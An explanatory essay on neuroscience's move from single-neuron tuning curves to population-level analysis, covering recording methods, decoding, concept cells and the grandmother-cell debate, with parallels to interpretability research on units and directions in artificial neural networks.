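# From single neurons to neural populations: the shift in neuroscience and its lessons for studying artificial neural networks

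## How neurons are recorded and described, singly and together

A brain processes information through neurons, cells that signal to one another with brief electrical pulses. For most of the twentieth century, neuroscientists explained perception, memory and movement by finding out what each neuron responds to, one cell at a time. Many now try to explain the joint activity of a large group of neurons, called a population, partly because many cells in the higher areas of the brain have responses that make little sense on their own. People who study artificial neural networks, the software behind image classifiers and chatbots, face the same choice between finding out what a single component responds to and looking for patterns spread over thousands of components.

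The disagreement over the right unit of analysis is partly empirical and partly about what should count as an explanation, but a fair amount of it comes from loose use of words such as "represents" and "encodes". This section therefore starts with the measurements.

### One neuron and its tuning curve

A neuron's pulse, called a spike, lasts about a millisecond and looks much the same each time, so what varies is when spikes occur and how many there are. An electrode in the tissue picks up voltage changes from several cells near its tip. Researchers filter the signal, mark each excursion past a threshold and group the marked waveforms by shape, a step called spike sorting. They assume that each shape comes from one cell, so even a "single neuron" in a recording is an inference. Bayones, Narain and Rossi-Pool (2026) point out in *The geometry of cognition* that spike sorting often still needs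 correction by hand.

In an invented example, an experimenter records a neuron in an animal's visual cortex while showing the animal a bar of light for half a second, five times at each of four orientations. For the vertical bar, the spike counts are 14, 9, 12, 11 and 14. The average is 12 spikes in half a second, a firing rate of 24 spikes per second. For the horizontal bar, the counts are 3, 1, 2, 2 and 2, or 4 spikes per second on average, and each diagonal gives 12 per second. These four averages, plotted against orientation, form the neuron's tuning curve, which peaks at vertical. The more the curve rises and falls, the more selective the neuron is. A neighbouring neuron that averages 9 spikes per second at every orientation has a flat curve, and researchers would call it non-selective for orientation. It might still be selective for colour, or for something nobody has tested.

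Averaging over trials makes the tuning curve smooth but hides the variation between trials. The counts for the vertical bar ranged from 9 to 14, and the animal can't average them because it sees the bar once and has to act on that one response. The tuning curve also shows how the neuron responds to each stimulus, which is the experimenter's question. In *Neural Representation and the Cortical Code*, deCharms and Zador (2000) contrast this with the reverse question, which stimulus produced this response, which they consider closer to the organism's position.

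### From one electrode to a million cells

Recording equipment strongly influenced which questions researchers asked. Glaser and Kording (2016) observe in *The Development and Analysis of Integrated Neuroscience Data* that researchers using single electrodes could only ask how individual neurons respond to stimuli and relate to behaviour. Urai, Doiron and colleagues (2021) write in *Large-scale neural recordings call for new insights to link brain and behavior* that experimenters usually hand-picked cells that responded strongly to a variable chosen in advance, such as visual motion or contrast. The data therefore seldom included cells with no clear response.

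Stevenson Lab's *Tracking Advances in Neural Recording*, a running tally of experiments that record from several cells at once, dates the first to 1929, in a frog nerve, and the start of recording with multiple electrodes to about 1950. Progress was slow for decades. Tetrodes, bundles of four fine wires, spread from about 1990. A spike reaches the four tips with different strengths, so two cells that look alike on one wire can be distinguished by comparing all four. The Utah array, which its inventors described in 1997, is a grid of about a hundred needles pressed into the surface of the cortex. By 2016, Kohn, Coen-Cagli and colleagues described recordings of a hundred neurons at a time as quite common in *Correlations and Neuronal Population Information*.

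Dense silicon probes brought the next large increase in the number of neurons recorded at once. *Fully Integrated Silicon Probes for High-Density Recording of Neural Activity* (Jun, Steinmetz and colleagues, 2017) introduced Neuropixels, a probe with 960 recording sites on a ten-millimetre shank, of which 384 can record at once. Earlier probes had picked up a few dozen neurons per shank. One Neuropixels probe in an awake mouse recorded 206 neurons, and a pair recorded 741 from five brain structures.

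Calcium imaging can record even more neurons at once. Calcium flows into a neuron when it spikes, and a fluorescent indicator brightens in response, so a microscope can record thousands of cells together. Urai and colleagues cite a 2013 recording of about 80 percent of the 100,000 neurons in a larval zebrafish, and a 2021 recording that reached a million cells in a mouse, around a tenth of its cortex. These counts are not comparable with those from electrodes, because the indicator is slow and a cell's brightness is only a coarse proxy for when and how often it fired. Recording more cells also means losing some speed, depth or clarity. For electrodes alone, Stevenson and Kording estimated in 2011 that the number of simultaneously recorded neurons doubles every 7.4 years; xcorr's *accelerating progress in brain recording tech* (2021) gives Stevenson's updated figure as six years.

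Probes of this kind record whatever cells lie along their path, so the sample differs from a hand-picked one. In a 2019 experiment that Urai and colleagues describe, Neuropixels probes recorded about 30,000 neurons in mice that were making judgements about visual stimuli. Only about 18 percent of the neurons in primary visual cortex responded to the striped patterns on the screen. Other images might have activated more of them. Still, the older picture, in which most cells have a clear preference, must come partly from how researchers searched for cells. Bayones and colleagues give a second reason for the shift to populations, unrelated to cell counts: many neurons show mixed selectivity, meaning they respond to combinations of task variables.

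### Two neurons and four trials

A small invented example can illustrate the vocabulary of population analysis. A researcher records two neurons at the same time while an animal sees stimulus A twice and stimulus B twice.

| Trial | Stimulus | Neuron 1 (spikes) | Neuron 2 (spikes) | Neuron 1 minus neuron 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | 12 | 8 | 4 |
| 2 | A | 18 | 14 | 4 |
| 3 | B | 8 | 8 | 0 |
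| 4 | B | 14 | 14 | 0 |

A graph can show the counts of both neurons, with neuron 1's on the horizontal axis and neuron 2's on the vertical axis. Each trial is one point, and trial 1 lies 12 across and 8 up. This graph is the state space of the two neurons. The state space of a hundred neurons has a hundred axes, so nobody can draw it, but the arithmetic is the same.

Neuron 1 is selective because it averages 15 spikes for A and 11 for B, while neuron 2 averages 11 for both and is non-selective. But neuron 1 alone cannot sort the trials by stimulus, because it fired more on trial 4, with stimulus B, than on trial 1, with stimulus A. Subtracting neuron 2's count from neuron 1's gives 4 on both A trials and 0 on both B trials, so a cut-off at 2 sorts all four.

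The subtraction is a weighted combination, with weight +1 on neuron 1 and −1 on neuron 2. Geometrically it is a line that slants across the state space at 45 degrees to both axes, and the word for such a line is a direction. To read the activity along a direction, one multiplies each neuron's count by its weight and adds up. Weights and cut-off together make a decoder, a procedure that predicts the stimulus from the activity. This one is linear, since it uses nothing but a weighted sum. Linear decoders appeal to neuroscientists because, as Kohn and colleagues explain, a real circuit could implement one: the weights would be the strengths of the synapses onto a neuron further along. (Four trials are far too few to trust a decoder. In practice researchers fit the weights on some trials and test them on others.)

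The subtraction works because the two neurons' spike counts vary together. When stimulus A was repeated, both neurons fired six more spikes on the second showing than on the first, and the same happened with B. This shared variation from trial to trial is called noise correlation. Researchers measure it as the correlation coefficient of two neurons' spike counts over repeats of one stimulus. The word "noise" is a little misleading, because a change in the animal's engagement affects the firing of many neurons at once and looks random only to someone who records one cell at a time.

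In the table the noise correlation is a perfect 1, which is unrealistic. Kohn and colleagues give average values of 0.01 to 0.2 for real recordings, and their measure of how much a linear decoder can extract, linear Fisher information, shows how much that matters:

I = f′ᵀ Q⁻¹ f′

Here f′ lists how much each neuron's average response changes with the stimulus, and Q is the table of their noise variances and covariances. For a selective neuron paired with a non-selective one of equal noise variance, the formula reduces to I₁ / (1 − ρ²), where I₁ is the information in the selective neuron alone and ρ is the noise correlation. At ρ = 0.2, the non-selective partner adds about 4 percent to the information. Any number of such partners, all correlated at 0.2 with the selective neuron and with each other, would together add at most 25 percent. So a neuron with a flat tuning curve can improve a decoder,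 but only modestly in this simple arrangement.

Shared noise can also make a stimulus harder to decode. If a decoder averages N neurons, each with noise variance σ² and each pair with noise correlation ρ, the variance of the average is σ²(ρ + (1 − ρ)/N). As neurons are added, this variance falls towards ρσ² but never below it. At ρ = 0.1, the average of ten thousand neurons is no steadier than the average of ten independent ones. A decoder that compares neurons instead of averaging them is unaffected by noise that raises all their responses equally, but it cannot distinguish a change of stimulus from noise that shifts the pattern of activity in exactly the same way.

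None of this is visible if the neurons are recorded on different days. A researcher would then know that neuron 1 fired 12 and 18 times for A and that neuron 2 fired 8 and 14 times, but not which counts came from the same trial. Researchers still commonly build state spaces from separate recordings. *Sequential selection of economic good and action in medial frontal cortex* (2015) combines the average responses of 128 neurons from two monkeys into one 128-dimensional space. This is a legitimate way to study average responses, but it can't be used to study noise correlation.

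"The direction for A against B" is also ambiguous, because there are at least two ways to find it. *Compositionality of social gaze in the prefrontal-amygdala circuits* (2025) takes the difference between the average firing rates in two conditions. In the table, that difference is 4 for neuron 1 and 0 for neuron 2, so the direction lies along neuron 1's axis. *Control of working memory by phase–amplitude coupling of human hippocampal neurons* (2024) trains a linear classifier and takes the direction perpendicular to its boundary. The boundary used above gives the slanting direction, 45 degrees away from the first. The difference of averages shows how the average responses change with the stimulus, and the classifier's direction also takes account of noise in the responses.

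Suppose a third neuron's count is always the average of the other two, giving 10, 16, 8 and 14 on the four trials. The state space now has three axes, but all four points lie on one flat sheet within it, so two directions are enough to locate each point. A flat part of the state space like this is called a subspace. Bayones and colleagues prefer the word manifold when the states of a circuit reliably trace out a particular shape, which may be curved. Researchers have to measure how many directions a real population needs, and they disagree about the number.

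### The same geometry in an artificial network

A unit in an artificial neural network multiplies each of its inputs by a weight, adds the products and a constant, and passes the sum through a simple function, such as one that replaces negative numbers with zero. The result is the unit's activation. Units that compute at the same stage form a layer, and the list of their activations for one input to the network is the layer's activation vector. That vector is a point in a state space with one axis per unit.

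Suppose a network receives two pictures of cats and two of dogs. Two of its units have activations of 1.2 and 0.8 for the first cat, 1.8 and 1.4 for the second, 0.8 and 0.8 for the first dog, and 1.4 and 1.4 for the second. These are the table's numbers divided by ten, so the direction with weights +1 and −1 separates cats from dogs just as it separated A from B. If a unit in the next layer has those weights and a constant of −0.2, its activation is 0.2 for either cat and 0 for either dog. A unit is a linear decoder of the layer before it, followed by a simple function. Researchers who study language models usually call a decoder they train themselves a probe.

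People often compare two activation vectors by their cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between them. Bayones and colleagues describe the same measure for neurons. Cosine similarity ignores the overall level of activation, so the two dogs have a similarity of exactly 1, although one vector is nearly twice as long as the other. The review *Neural population geometry* (2021) proposes using this kind of geometry to study both biological and artificial networks.

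Artificial networks only partly match brains here. An ordinary trained classifier gives the same activations whenever it receives the same picture, so it has no noise correlation in the strict sense, only variation between different pictures of one class. Researchers can also read every unit, so they have no sampling problem. But they cannot assume that each unit represents one feature, because a layer may represent more features than it has units, along overlapping directions (superposition).

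### Correlated, decodable, used

Neuron 2 in the table has the same average response to A and B, so its activity does not correlate with the stimulus, but it does improve a decoder that also has access to neuron 1. Whether the animal benefits depends on what the next cell does with the two inputs. A cell that subtracts one from the other can distinguish A from B on every trial. A cell that adds them receives 20 and 32 for A and 16 and 28 for B, and no single cut-off separates A from B. In an animal whose next cell adds the inputs, the stimulus can still be decoded from the pair, but the brain does not use that information.

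deCharms and Zador made the point with a thought experiment. Two neurons in an area that handles visual motion receive identical input and respond identically, but one of them has no axon, the fibre that carries spikes to other cells. An experimenter who records from both will find the same tuning curve and decode the same information. Only one of them can affect anything the animal does. The authors therefore ask two things of a representation: content, the information in the signal, and function, the effect of the signal on thought or behaviour. Function can change while content stays put. In another of their examples, a neuron finely tuned to complex sounds does nothing during sleep except help to trigger a startle at any loud noise, and for the sleeping animal it indicates a loud noise and no more.

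A recording can show what information a neuron's activity carries, but it is harder to establish what that activity does. If a neuron's random fluctuations correlate with the animal's choices while the stimulus stays the same, the neuron may well be driving those choices. But a neuron that merely shares these fluctuations with the true driver will show the same correlation. To tell the two apart, researchers have to silence the neuron (ablation) or stimulate it and see whether behaviour changes. This is easy in an artificial network, where they can set a unit's activation to zero, or remove one direction from the activation vector, and run the same input again.

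Ablating part of a circuit can show that the part is needed, but it takes a separate measurement to show that the part carries the information in question. deCharms and Zador imagine a pacemaker neuron that fires ten times a second whatever the animal sees or does. The circuit fails without this neuron, yet its spikes contain no information about stimulus or movement.

The answers can also point to different units in the same animal. In a 2005 experiment described by Urai and colleagues, Briggman and colleagues recorded about 150 neurons in the isolated nervous system of a leech. This preparation responds to sensory stimulation with the motor pattern for either swimming or crawling. Activity along one direction in the state space predicted which pattern would occur earlier than any single neuron did. The researchers also found one cell that biased the decision towards crawling when they stimulated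 it.

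## The case for the single neuron

Horace Barlow, a British physiologist, made the boldest case for explaining the brain one cell at a time. He had recorded from the frog's retina in the early 1950s. In 1959, Jerome Lettvin and his co-workers reported that the retina's output cells fall into five classes, each firing for its own pattern of light. In *Pattern Recognition and the Responses of Sensory Neurons*, Barlow (1969) recalls that he didn't believe much of this at first. By 1972 he had based a general theory on such cells.

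His 1972 paper, *Single Units and Sensation*, rests on five propositions, which he called dogmas and admitted were speculative. Information Philosopher's *Horace Barlow* reprints them. In plainer words:

1. To understand the nervous system, one has to study how individual cells interact, because behaviour depends on the pattern of those interactions. Anything larger or smaller than the cell is the wrong level.
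2. Sensory systems represent the stimulus as completely as possible with as few active neurons as possible.
3. Each sensory neuron has a trigger feature, the pattern that makes it fire. Development and experience match these features to patterns that recur in the animal's surroundings.
4. Perception corresponds to the activity of a few high-level neurons out of a very large number, and each of them stands for something about as complex as what a word stands for.
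5. When such a neuron fires fast, its trigger feature is very probably present.

Barlow expected few cells to be active because natural input is repetitive. Where a dark roof meets a bright sky, thousands of receptors along the edge carry nearly the same signal, and one cell that fires for the edge can replace them. If each stage of processing reduces repetition in this way, later stages need fewer active cells, and each active cell conveys more.

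William James had imagined a single "pontifical" cell on which all of experience converges. Barlow called his own high-level neurons "cardinal" cells because several would be active at once, like the words in a sentence. The better-known "grandmother cell", a hypothetical neuron that fires only for one's grandmother, is a stricter idea than any of Barlow's five propositions. Quian Quiroga's *Gnostic cells in the 21st century* compares these older ideas with more recent recordings.

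In a stronger version of his first proposition, Barlow claimed that describing how a cell responds to other cells and influences them is enough to understand what the nervous system does. The vision theorist David Marr partly agreed, because nothing else in the brain watches what the cells are doing. But he objected that such a description leaves out what the cells compute and why, which he thought needed a separate theory.

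### Cells with a clear preference

David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel supplied the classic example. In papers published in 1959 and 1962, they reported recordings from single cells in the visual cortex of anaesthetised cats. Many cells responded weakly to spots of light but strongly to a bar or edge at one orientation. "Simple" cells responded only when the bar was at a particular place, while "complex" cells responded to it anywhere within a small region. Hubel and Wiesel also suggested that a simple cell receives input from several cells whose round patches of sensitivity lie in a row, so that only a bar along that row activates all of them together. A good part of the example's appeal was that this wiring would explain the simple cell's tuning curve.

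Orientation cells fit Barlow's first three propositions better than his fifth. Their firing also depends on contrast, so a moderate rate might mean a faint bar at the preferred angle or a bright bar at a less preferred one, and these can't be distinguished from one cell's firing rate alone.

The most famous evidence for his fourth proposition comes from human patients. Surgeons sometimes implant electrodes in people with severe epilepsy to find where seizures begin, and fine wires at the tips can record single neurons. Quian Quiroga, Reddy and colleagues (2005), in *Invariant visual representation by single neurons in the human brain*, recorded from eight such patients in the medial temporal lobe, a region deep in the brain that includes the hippocampus and amygdala and is important for memory. They obtained 993 recordings, 343 from single neurons and 650 from clusters of neurons whose spikes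 they could not separate.

In a first session, each patient saw about 94 pictures of famous people, landmarks, animals and objects. The researchers noted which pictures triggered a response and later showed the patient three to eight different views of each picture's subject. They counted a response only if it exceeded the baseline by five standard deviations and contained at least two spikes. By this criterion, 132 of the 993 recordings showed a response to at least one picture, and on average these showed responses to 2.8 percent of the pictures.

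One patient saw 87 pictures, including seven photographs of the actress Jennifer Aniston on her own. A neuron in the patient's hippocampus fired about five spikes for each of those seven and was almost silent for the rest, including photographs of her with Brad Pitt. In another patient, a neuron responded to photographs of Halle Berry, to a drawing of her, to pictures of her in costume as Catwoman and to her written name. In tests, 51 of the 132 neurons responded more consistently to different views of one subject than to random sets of pictures. People now call neurons like these concept cells.

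Quian Quiroga and colleagues did not claim that each cell stands for one thing. Eight of the 51 cells responded to two different subjects, and the researchers were suspicious of how quickly they had found effective pictures. If a cell responded to only one thing, half an hour of celebrity photographs would probably not include it. Quian Quiroga's supplement to the paper, *Invariance of Single Cells in Human MTL*, describes a neuron that responded to both the Sydney Opera House and Aniston with Pitt.

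Concept cells support Barlow's fourth proposition only indirectly, by showing that the brain builds cells of this kind somewhere. The proposition concerns perception, but concept cells are found in the medial temporal lobe, and people who lose parts of it on both sides generally still perceive pictures normally.

Cao, Wang and colleagues (2025) doubt that most of these cells represent identity. In *Feature-based encoding of face identity by single neurons in the human amygdala*, they recorded 3,581 neurons in 19 patients and found cells that responded to faces with shared visual features. Such a cell will look like an identity cell if only one face in the set has those features. Visual resemblance cannot explain why a neuron responds to Halle Berry's written name, but only eight of the 132 responded to names in the 2005 study.

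### The same person in another story

If a concept cell represents a person, its response to that person should stay the same when the context changes. In rats and monkeys, hippocampal cells often change their firing when the environment or the task changes. In *Lack of context modulation in human single neuron responses*, Rey, Panagiotaropoulos and colleagues (2025) studied nine patients to test whether human concept cells do the same. Each patient learned four short stories, two about each of two people (or, in a few sessions, places) already known to make a neuron respond. In one story, the narrator visits the Iguazu waterfalls around Christmas, runs into Jackie Chan and hears that he likes the narrator's colourful shirt.

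Of 737 recordings, 33 distinguished the two people or places while the patients were learning, and only one of these also changed with the story. The team could follow 22 of the 33 into the recall phase, when patients told the stories from memory. Of these 22, 16 still distinguished the people and none distinguished the stories. A decoder using every neuron in a session identified the person 84 percent of the time but the story only 46 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing.

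Bausch, Niediek and colleagues (2026), in *Distinct neuronal populations in the human brain combine content and context*, found that context affected the firing of some neurons. Their patients read a question such as "Bigger?" or "Last seen in real life?", saw two of four pictures one after the other, and picked the one that fitted the question. Among 3,109 neurons in 16 patients, the firing of 597 varied with the picture and that of 200 varied with the question. Only 73 varied with both, and 50 responded to particular pairings of picture and question. The overlap was larger in the hippocampus, where about a fifth of the neurons that varied with the picture also varied with the question.

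These two studies conflict less than they seem to. The stories were background, whereas Bausch's patients could not answer without the question. Bausch's patients also completed 300 trials, compared with 40 to 60 story presentations in the other study, which made small effects easier to detect. *Single neurons in the human medial temporal lobe flexibly shift representations*, a 2023 preprint by Donoghue, Cao and colleagues, reports neurons that changed what they represented between a spatial task and a memory task. This suggests that the stability of a neuron's representation depends on how different the tasks are.

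Bausch's result only partly supports the single-neuron view. Most picture cells responded to the same pictures whichever question was asked, and many question cells responded to the same question whichever picture was shown. But remembering a picture together with its question seems to require both kinds of cell to fire at once.

### How selective is a cell that responded once?

A patient in these studies sees about ninety pictures out of the many thousands of things he or she could recognise. Waydo, Kraskov and colleagues (2006), in *Sparse Representation in the Human Medial Temporal Lobe*, asked what such a small test can reveal. Let a be the fraction of all the things a person knows to which a given cell responds. If the cell responds to each picture independently with probability a, then over S pictures

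P(no response) = (1 − a)^S

P(exactly one response) = S · a · (1 − a)^(S − 1)

The team estimated a from 1,425 recordings in 11 patients. They treated every value of a as equally likely at first, used Bayes' rule to update on the responses in each session, and averaged the results over sessions. The mean was 0.54 percent, or 1.2 percent with a looser criterion for a response.

With a = 0.0054 and S = 88, the formulas give a 62 percent chance that a cell stays silent for the whole session and a 30 percent chance that it responds to exactly one picture. So 38 percent of cells respond to at least one picture, and nearly four-fifths of those respond to only one, which would make them look like grandmother cells. But if the patient can recognise 10,000 to 30,000 things, as Waydo and colleagues assume, the same cell responds to between 50 and 150 of them. With roughly a billion neurons in the region,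 about 5 million would respond to any one thing.

The estimate treats all cells as equally selective, which is probably wrong. It predicts about 16 responsive recordings in a typical session, but the researchers found about 8, and those responded to an average of at least two pictures each rather than the predicted 1.3. Some cells must be less selective than the average, while others may be much more selective or do a different job. Waydo and colleagues regard the figure as an upper bound, because electrodes miss cells that never fire and because patients saw mostly familiar things. Even so, a code in which fewer than one cell in a hundred responds to a typical picture is close to what Barlow expected. The same paper cites a figure of about 33 percent for part of the monkey's visual cortex, which is far from what he expected.

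### Bowers's defence of the grandmother cell

Jeffrey Bowers, a psychologist at the University of Bristol, thinks neuroscientists dismissed the grandmother cell too quickly. In *On the biological plausibility of grandmother cells* (2009), he argued that neural recordings are compatible with "localist" models, in which one unit stands for one word, face or object. His version of the grandmother cell represents only something the animal already knows. The cell may also respond weakly to similar things, and recognition happens when its firing passes a threshold.

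Bowers has used that restriction to challenge a prominent experiment. In 2017 Chang and Tsao reported that face cells in monkeys respond along the axes of a 50-dimensional "face space", and concluded that no cell codes for an individual face. But Bowers points out in *The persistent and unreasonable confusion regarding grandmother cells* that the monkeys saw human faces they did not know, so nobody should expect them to have cells for those faces.

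A brain could also have a cell that stands for one word and still spread the processing of that word over many cells. The standard illustration is McClelland and Rumelhart's 1981 model of reading, which has a layer of letter units below a layer of word units. The word TIME activates four letter units, each of which also serves many other words, and together they activate a single unit for TIME. The model therefore represents a word with several units in the letter layer (a distributed code) and with one unit in the word layer (a localist code). BLUR activates its own word unit strongly and the unit for BLUE weakly, so a cell that responds weakly to a second thing does not necessarily stand for both.

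Such cells could help a brain represent several things at once without confusing them. Suppose four units represent four names. RACHEL activates units 1 and 2, MONICA 3 and 4, JOEY 1 and 3, and PHOEBE 2 and 4. If RACHEL and MONICA are represented at the same time, all four units are active, exactly as they would be for JOEY and PHOEBE, so the activity doesn't show which pair is represented. Giving each name its own unit removes the ambiguity. According to the University of Bristol, Bowers and colleagues reported in 2014 that artificial networks learn highly selective units to avoid this problem, and suggested that the cortex may do the same to support short-term memory.

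David Plaut and James McClelland, who both build distributed models, replied to the 2009 paper in *Locating Object Knowledge in the Brain* (2010). Bowers had suggested that the 50 to 150 stimuli in Waydo's estimate might all represent the same person. Plaut and McClelland answered that the estimate counts distinct things, so a cell that stands for one thing responds to a fraction *a* = 1/U of the U things a person knows. Even if *a* were 0.2 percent, the low end of the likely range, the person would know only 500 things, far too few for an adult. This seems to rule out Bowers's reading of the average, but not a minority of far more selective cells.

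Their broader objection is that no recording can prove Bowers right, because an experimenter would have to test every other stimulus to show that a neuron responds to only one. They cite a study of 850 neurons in the monkey temporal lobe, which found one that responded strongly to only one of 27 faces. That neuron might also have responded to a face that wasn't tested, and the result doesn't explain what the other 849 neurons were doing.

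They think Bowers is making a claim about where knowledge is stored, and an intervention could test that claim. Deleting the TIME unit from the reading model stops the model from treating TIME as a word. The same test could fail in a brain, because most localist theories allow several copies of each cell, and the loss of one would then go unnoticed.

### Driving one cell

Adding spikes to a neuron is easier than removing the neuron, and it tests whether a single neuron can affect behaviour at all. Brecht, Schneider and colleagues (2004), in *Whisker movements evoked by stimulation of single pyramidal cells in rat motor cortex*, made one neuron at a time fire and saw small whisker movements. Houweling and Brecht (2008), in *Behavioural report of single neuron stimulation in somatosensory cortex*, tested whether rats could detect spikes in a single sensory neuron. They trained rats to respond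 to a weak current in barrel cortex, which receives signals from the whiskers, and then replaced the current with a short train of spikes in one neuron. The rats responded more often than on trials without stimulation, but the neuron produced an extra response on only about 5 percent of trials. Cells that appeared to be inhibitory had stronger and more variable effects than excitatory ones.

Later work in barrel cortex put the threshold for perception at about 14 neurons. *How many neurons are sufficient for perception of cortical activity?* notes that this is a tiny fraction of the roughly 2,000 cells in the upper layers of one "barrel" (the patch that serves a single whisker). The result is compatible with the earlier single-neuron finding if one cell can slightly influence the animal's behavior but it takes a dozen or so for the animal to notice.

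The finding that a single cortical cell can shift behaviour supports Barlow's view. But in deCharms and Zador's terms, these experiments establish only function, and the concept-cell recordings establish only content. The rats had also been trained to detect unnatural activity in that same patch of cortex.

### Named units in artificial networks

Researchers who wanted to understand artificial networks adopted the physiologists' method of picking a unit, finding what activates it, and naming it. They have a large advantage over physiologists because they can show a unit as many images as they like.

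Bau, Zhou and colleagues turned this into a measurement in *Network Dissection* (2017). They assembled images in which people had marked objects, parts, materials, textures and colours pixel by pixel. For each unit, they found the activation level it exceeded at only 0.5 percent of image locations, and marked the areas above that level. They then scored the unit on each concept by dividing the overlap between those areas and the areas people had marked by the total area the two covered. A unit counted as a detector for its highest-scoring concept if that score exceeded 0.04.

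They claimed that many individual units line up with concepts people recognise, and that units for objects appear even in networks trained only to classify scenes. They also tested whether the units' own axes are special compared with other directions. The threshold for a match is low, though, since two areas of equal size pass if they share about 8 percent of their pixels. The method also ignores all but the top half-percent of a unit's activations. A label such as "dog" therefore means that, of the concepts on the list, dogs best match what the unit responds to when it is most active.

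Radford, Jozefowicz and Sutskever found the "sentiment neuron" by accident in the same year. In *Learning to Generate Reviews and Discovering Sentiment* (2017), they trained a network with 4,096 units to predict the next character in 82 million Amazon product reviews. They then fitted a linear decoder to its activations to tell favourable reviews from unfavourable ones, using a penalty that pushes unneeded weights to zero, and noticed that most of the decoder's weight was on one unit. Applying a cut-off to that unit alone correctly classified 92.3 percent of a standard set of film reviews, compared with 92.9 percent using all 4,096 units. When they held the unit at a high or low value while the network wrote text, the reviews came out positive or negative.

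They concluded that the network had concentrated almost everything it retained about sentiment in one number. Fixing the unit's value is the artificial counterpart of Houweling and Brecht's experiment, but the effect is far larger. It shows that the unit can steer the text, but testing whether the network needs the unit requires ablation. The network was also trained only on reviews, where sentiment is about the most useful thing to track, so the finding may reflect the training text as much as networks in general.

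Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020), in *Zoom In*, came closest to Hubel and Wiesel's work. They studied units in an image classifier called InceptionV1 that each respond to curved edges at a particular orientation. They generated images that activate each unit most, inspected the photographs that activate it most, and tested it with artificial curves. As a curve rotates, one unit's activation falls while that of the unit tuned to the next orientation rises. They could also examine the connections between units directly, whereas Hubel and Wiesel had to guess how their neurons were connected. A curve unit receives positive weights from earlier units that detect line segments along its curve, and negative weights from those that detect segments at conflicting angles. When they set such weights by hand, the resulting units behaved much like the trained ones.

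From cases like this, Olah and colleagues argued that features are the basic parts of a neural network, that the connections between them form understandable circuits, and that similar features recur in different networks. They defined a feature as a direction, which may or may not coincide with a single unit. Curve features do coincide with single units, but the same article describes another unit in the network that responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs.

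## The case for the population

Even when neurons have clear preferences, researchers may have to combine their activity to learn what they encode. In the 1980s, Apostolos Georgopoulos and his co-workers studied monkey motor cortex cells that fired most when the arm moved in one direction, and less as the movement turned away from it. The tuning was so broad that one cell's firing rate gave only a rough idea of where the arm was going. The group's "population vector" combined the activity of many such cells into a single estimate of the arm's direction. In *The population doctrine revolution in cognitive neurophysiology*, Ebitz and Hayden (2021) count it among the forerunners of the modern population approach.

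### Four cells and one movement

Suppose that cell i fires at the following rate when the arm moves in direction θ:

r_i = b + m cos(θ − θ_i)

Here θ_i is the direction the cell prefers, b is its baseline rate, and m is how far the rate rises above baseline when the arm moves in that direction. In a made-up example, four cells have b = 20 and m = 10 spikes per second and prefer 0, 90, 180 and 270 degrees, where 0 is rightward and 90 is upward. The arm moves at 30 degrees.

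| Preferred direction | Firing rate | Rate minus baseline | Rightward part | Upward part |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0° | 28.7 | +8.7 | 8.7 | 0 |
| 90° | 25.0 | +5.0 | 0 | 5.0 |
| 180° | 11.3 | −8.7 | 8.7 | 0 |
| 270° | 15.0 | −5.0 | 0 | 5.0 |
| Sum | | | 17.3 | 10.0 |

Each cell contributes an arrow along its preferred direction, whose length is the difference between the cell's firing rate and its baseline. A cell that fires below baseline contributes an arrow pointing the opposite way, which is why the 180-degree cell adds to the rightward total. The four arrows add up to one that goes 17.3 to the right and 10 up, at an angle of 30 degrees. None of the cells prefers that direction. The first cell alone could not distinguish 30 degrees above the horizontal from 30 degrees below, because it fires at 28.7 for both.

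With only four cells, each one strongly affects the estimate. Without the 180-degree cell, the other three give an angle of 49 degrees. If 400 cells had evenly spread preferences, removing any one would shift the estimate by less than a fifth of a degree.

The population vector departs only modestly from the single-neuron view, since it still describes each cell simply, by its preferred direction. It is also a method experimenters use to decode neural activity, and the calculation does not show that the spinal cord adds vectors too. Ebitz and Hayden point out that finding a representation of movement velocity does not explain how the brain produces a fast movement. Many motor cortex researchers have since turned to how population activity changes over time, including the rotating patterns it forms during reaching.

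### What the population doctrine claims

Few neuroscientists would now deny that analysing neurons together is useful. The population doctrine is the stronger claim that the population is what computes. Some of its supporters are more confident of this than others.

Saxena and Cunningham (2019), in *Towards the neural population doctrine*, point to four areas where analysing neurons together has improved understanding: shared variability between neurons, decoding, changes in activity over time, and comparisons with artificial networks. They see a trend towards treating populations as "the essential unit of computation in many brain regions". This claim doesn't cover every region, so single cells may be the better unit in some.

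Ebitz and Hayden define the doctrine without that qualification, as the belief that the population, not the neuron, is the fundamental unit of computation. But they describe it as drawing level with the single-neuron doctrine, not replacing it. In their view, a population study treats a recording as a partial view of one large pattern of activity rather than as a sample of separate cells, however many cells are recorded. A researcher can therefore do population work with neurons recorded one at a time, or record thousands at once and still analyse them singly.

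This changes what researchers measure. Ebitz and Hayden ask what the population is tuned to, rather than what each cell is tuned to. A "coding dimension" is their term for a direction along which population activity changes with a stimulus or task variable, and cells with no clear tuning of their own can contribute to it. Representation engineering, which is used to read and steer language models along such directions, starts from a similar idea. In one study Ebitz and Hayden describe, Cohen and Maunsell used such a direction in visual area V4 to estimate how attention varied from trial to trial. The position of a single trial's activity along it predicted how accurately and quickly the animal would detect a subtle change in the stimulus.

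Another of their examples comes from the inferotemporal cortex, which is important for recognising objects. The population's activity at one moment is an arrow in state space, and its direction indicates which object the animal is looking at. Jaegle and colleagues found that the arrow's length, a measure of overall activity, predicts how well the animal will remember the object later. Ebitz and Hayden doubt that a single-neuron researcher would have looked for this, because it means combining cells that prefer the object on the screen with cells that prefer something else. The example supports population analysis as a way of making discoveries, but it does not show that the brain uses the arrow's length to form memories. Ebitz and Hayden themselves caution that although researchers can decode an option's value from many brain regions, the signal may be only a by-product of choosing.

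A bolder argument for the doctrine starts from anatomy. A typical pyramidal cell, the main excitatory cell of the cortex, probably receives connections from tens of thousands of other cells and sends out about as many, and most of these connections are weak. Some proponents conclude that any one neuron is dispensable and that the important properties of a circuit are emergent, meaning that they belong to the group and not to any single neuron. But a circuit may survive the loss of a cell only because other cells do the same job, which most localist theories already allow. The finding that rats responded to spikes in one cortical neuron also suggests that a single cell sometimes matters.

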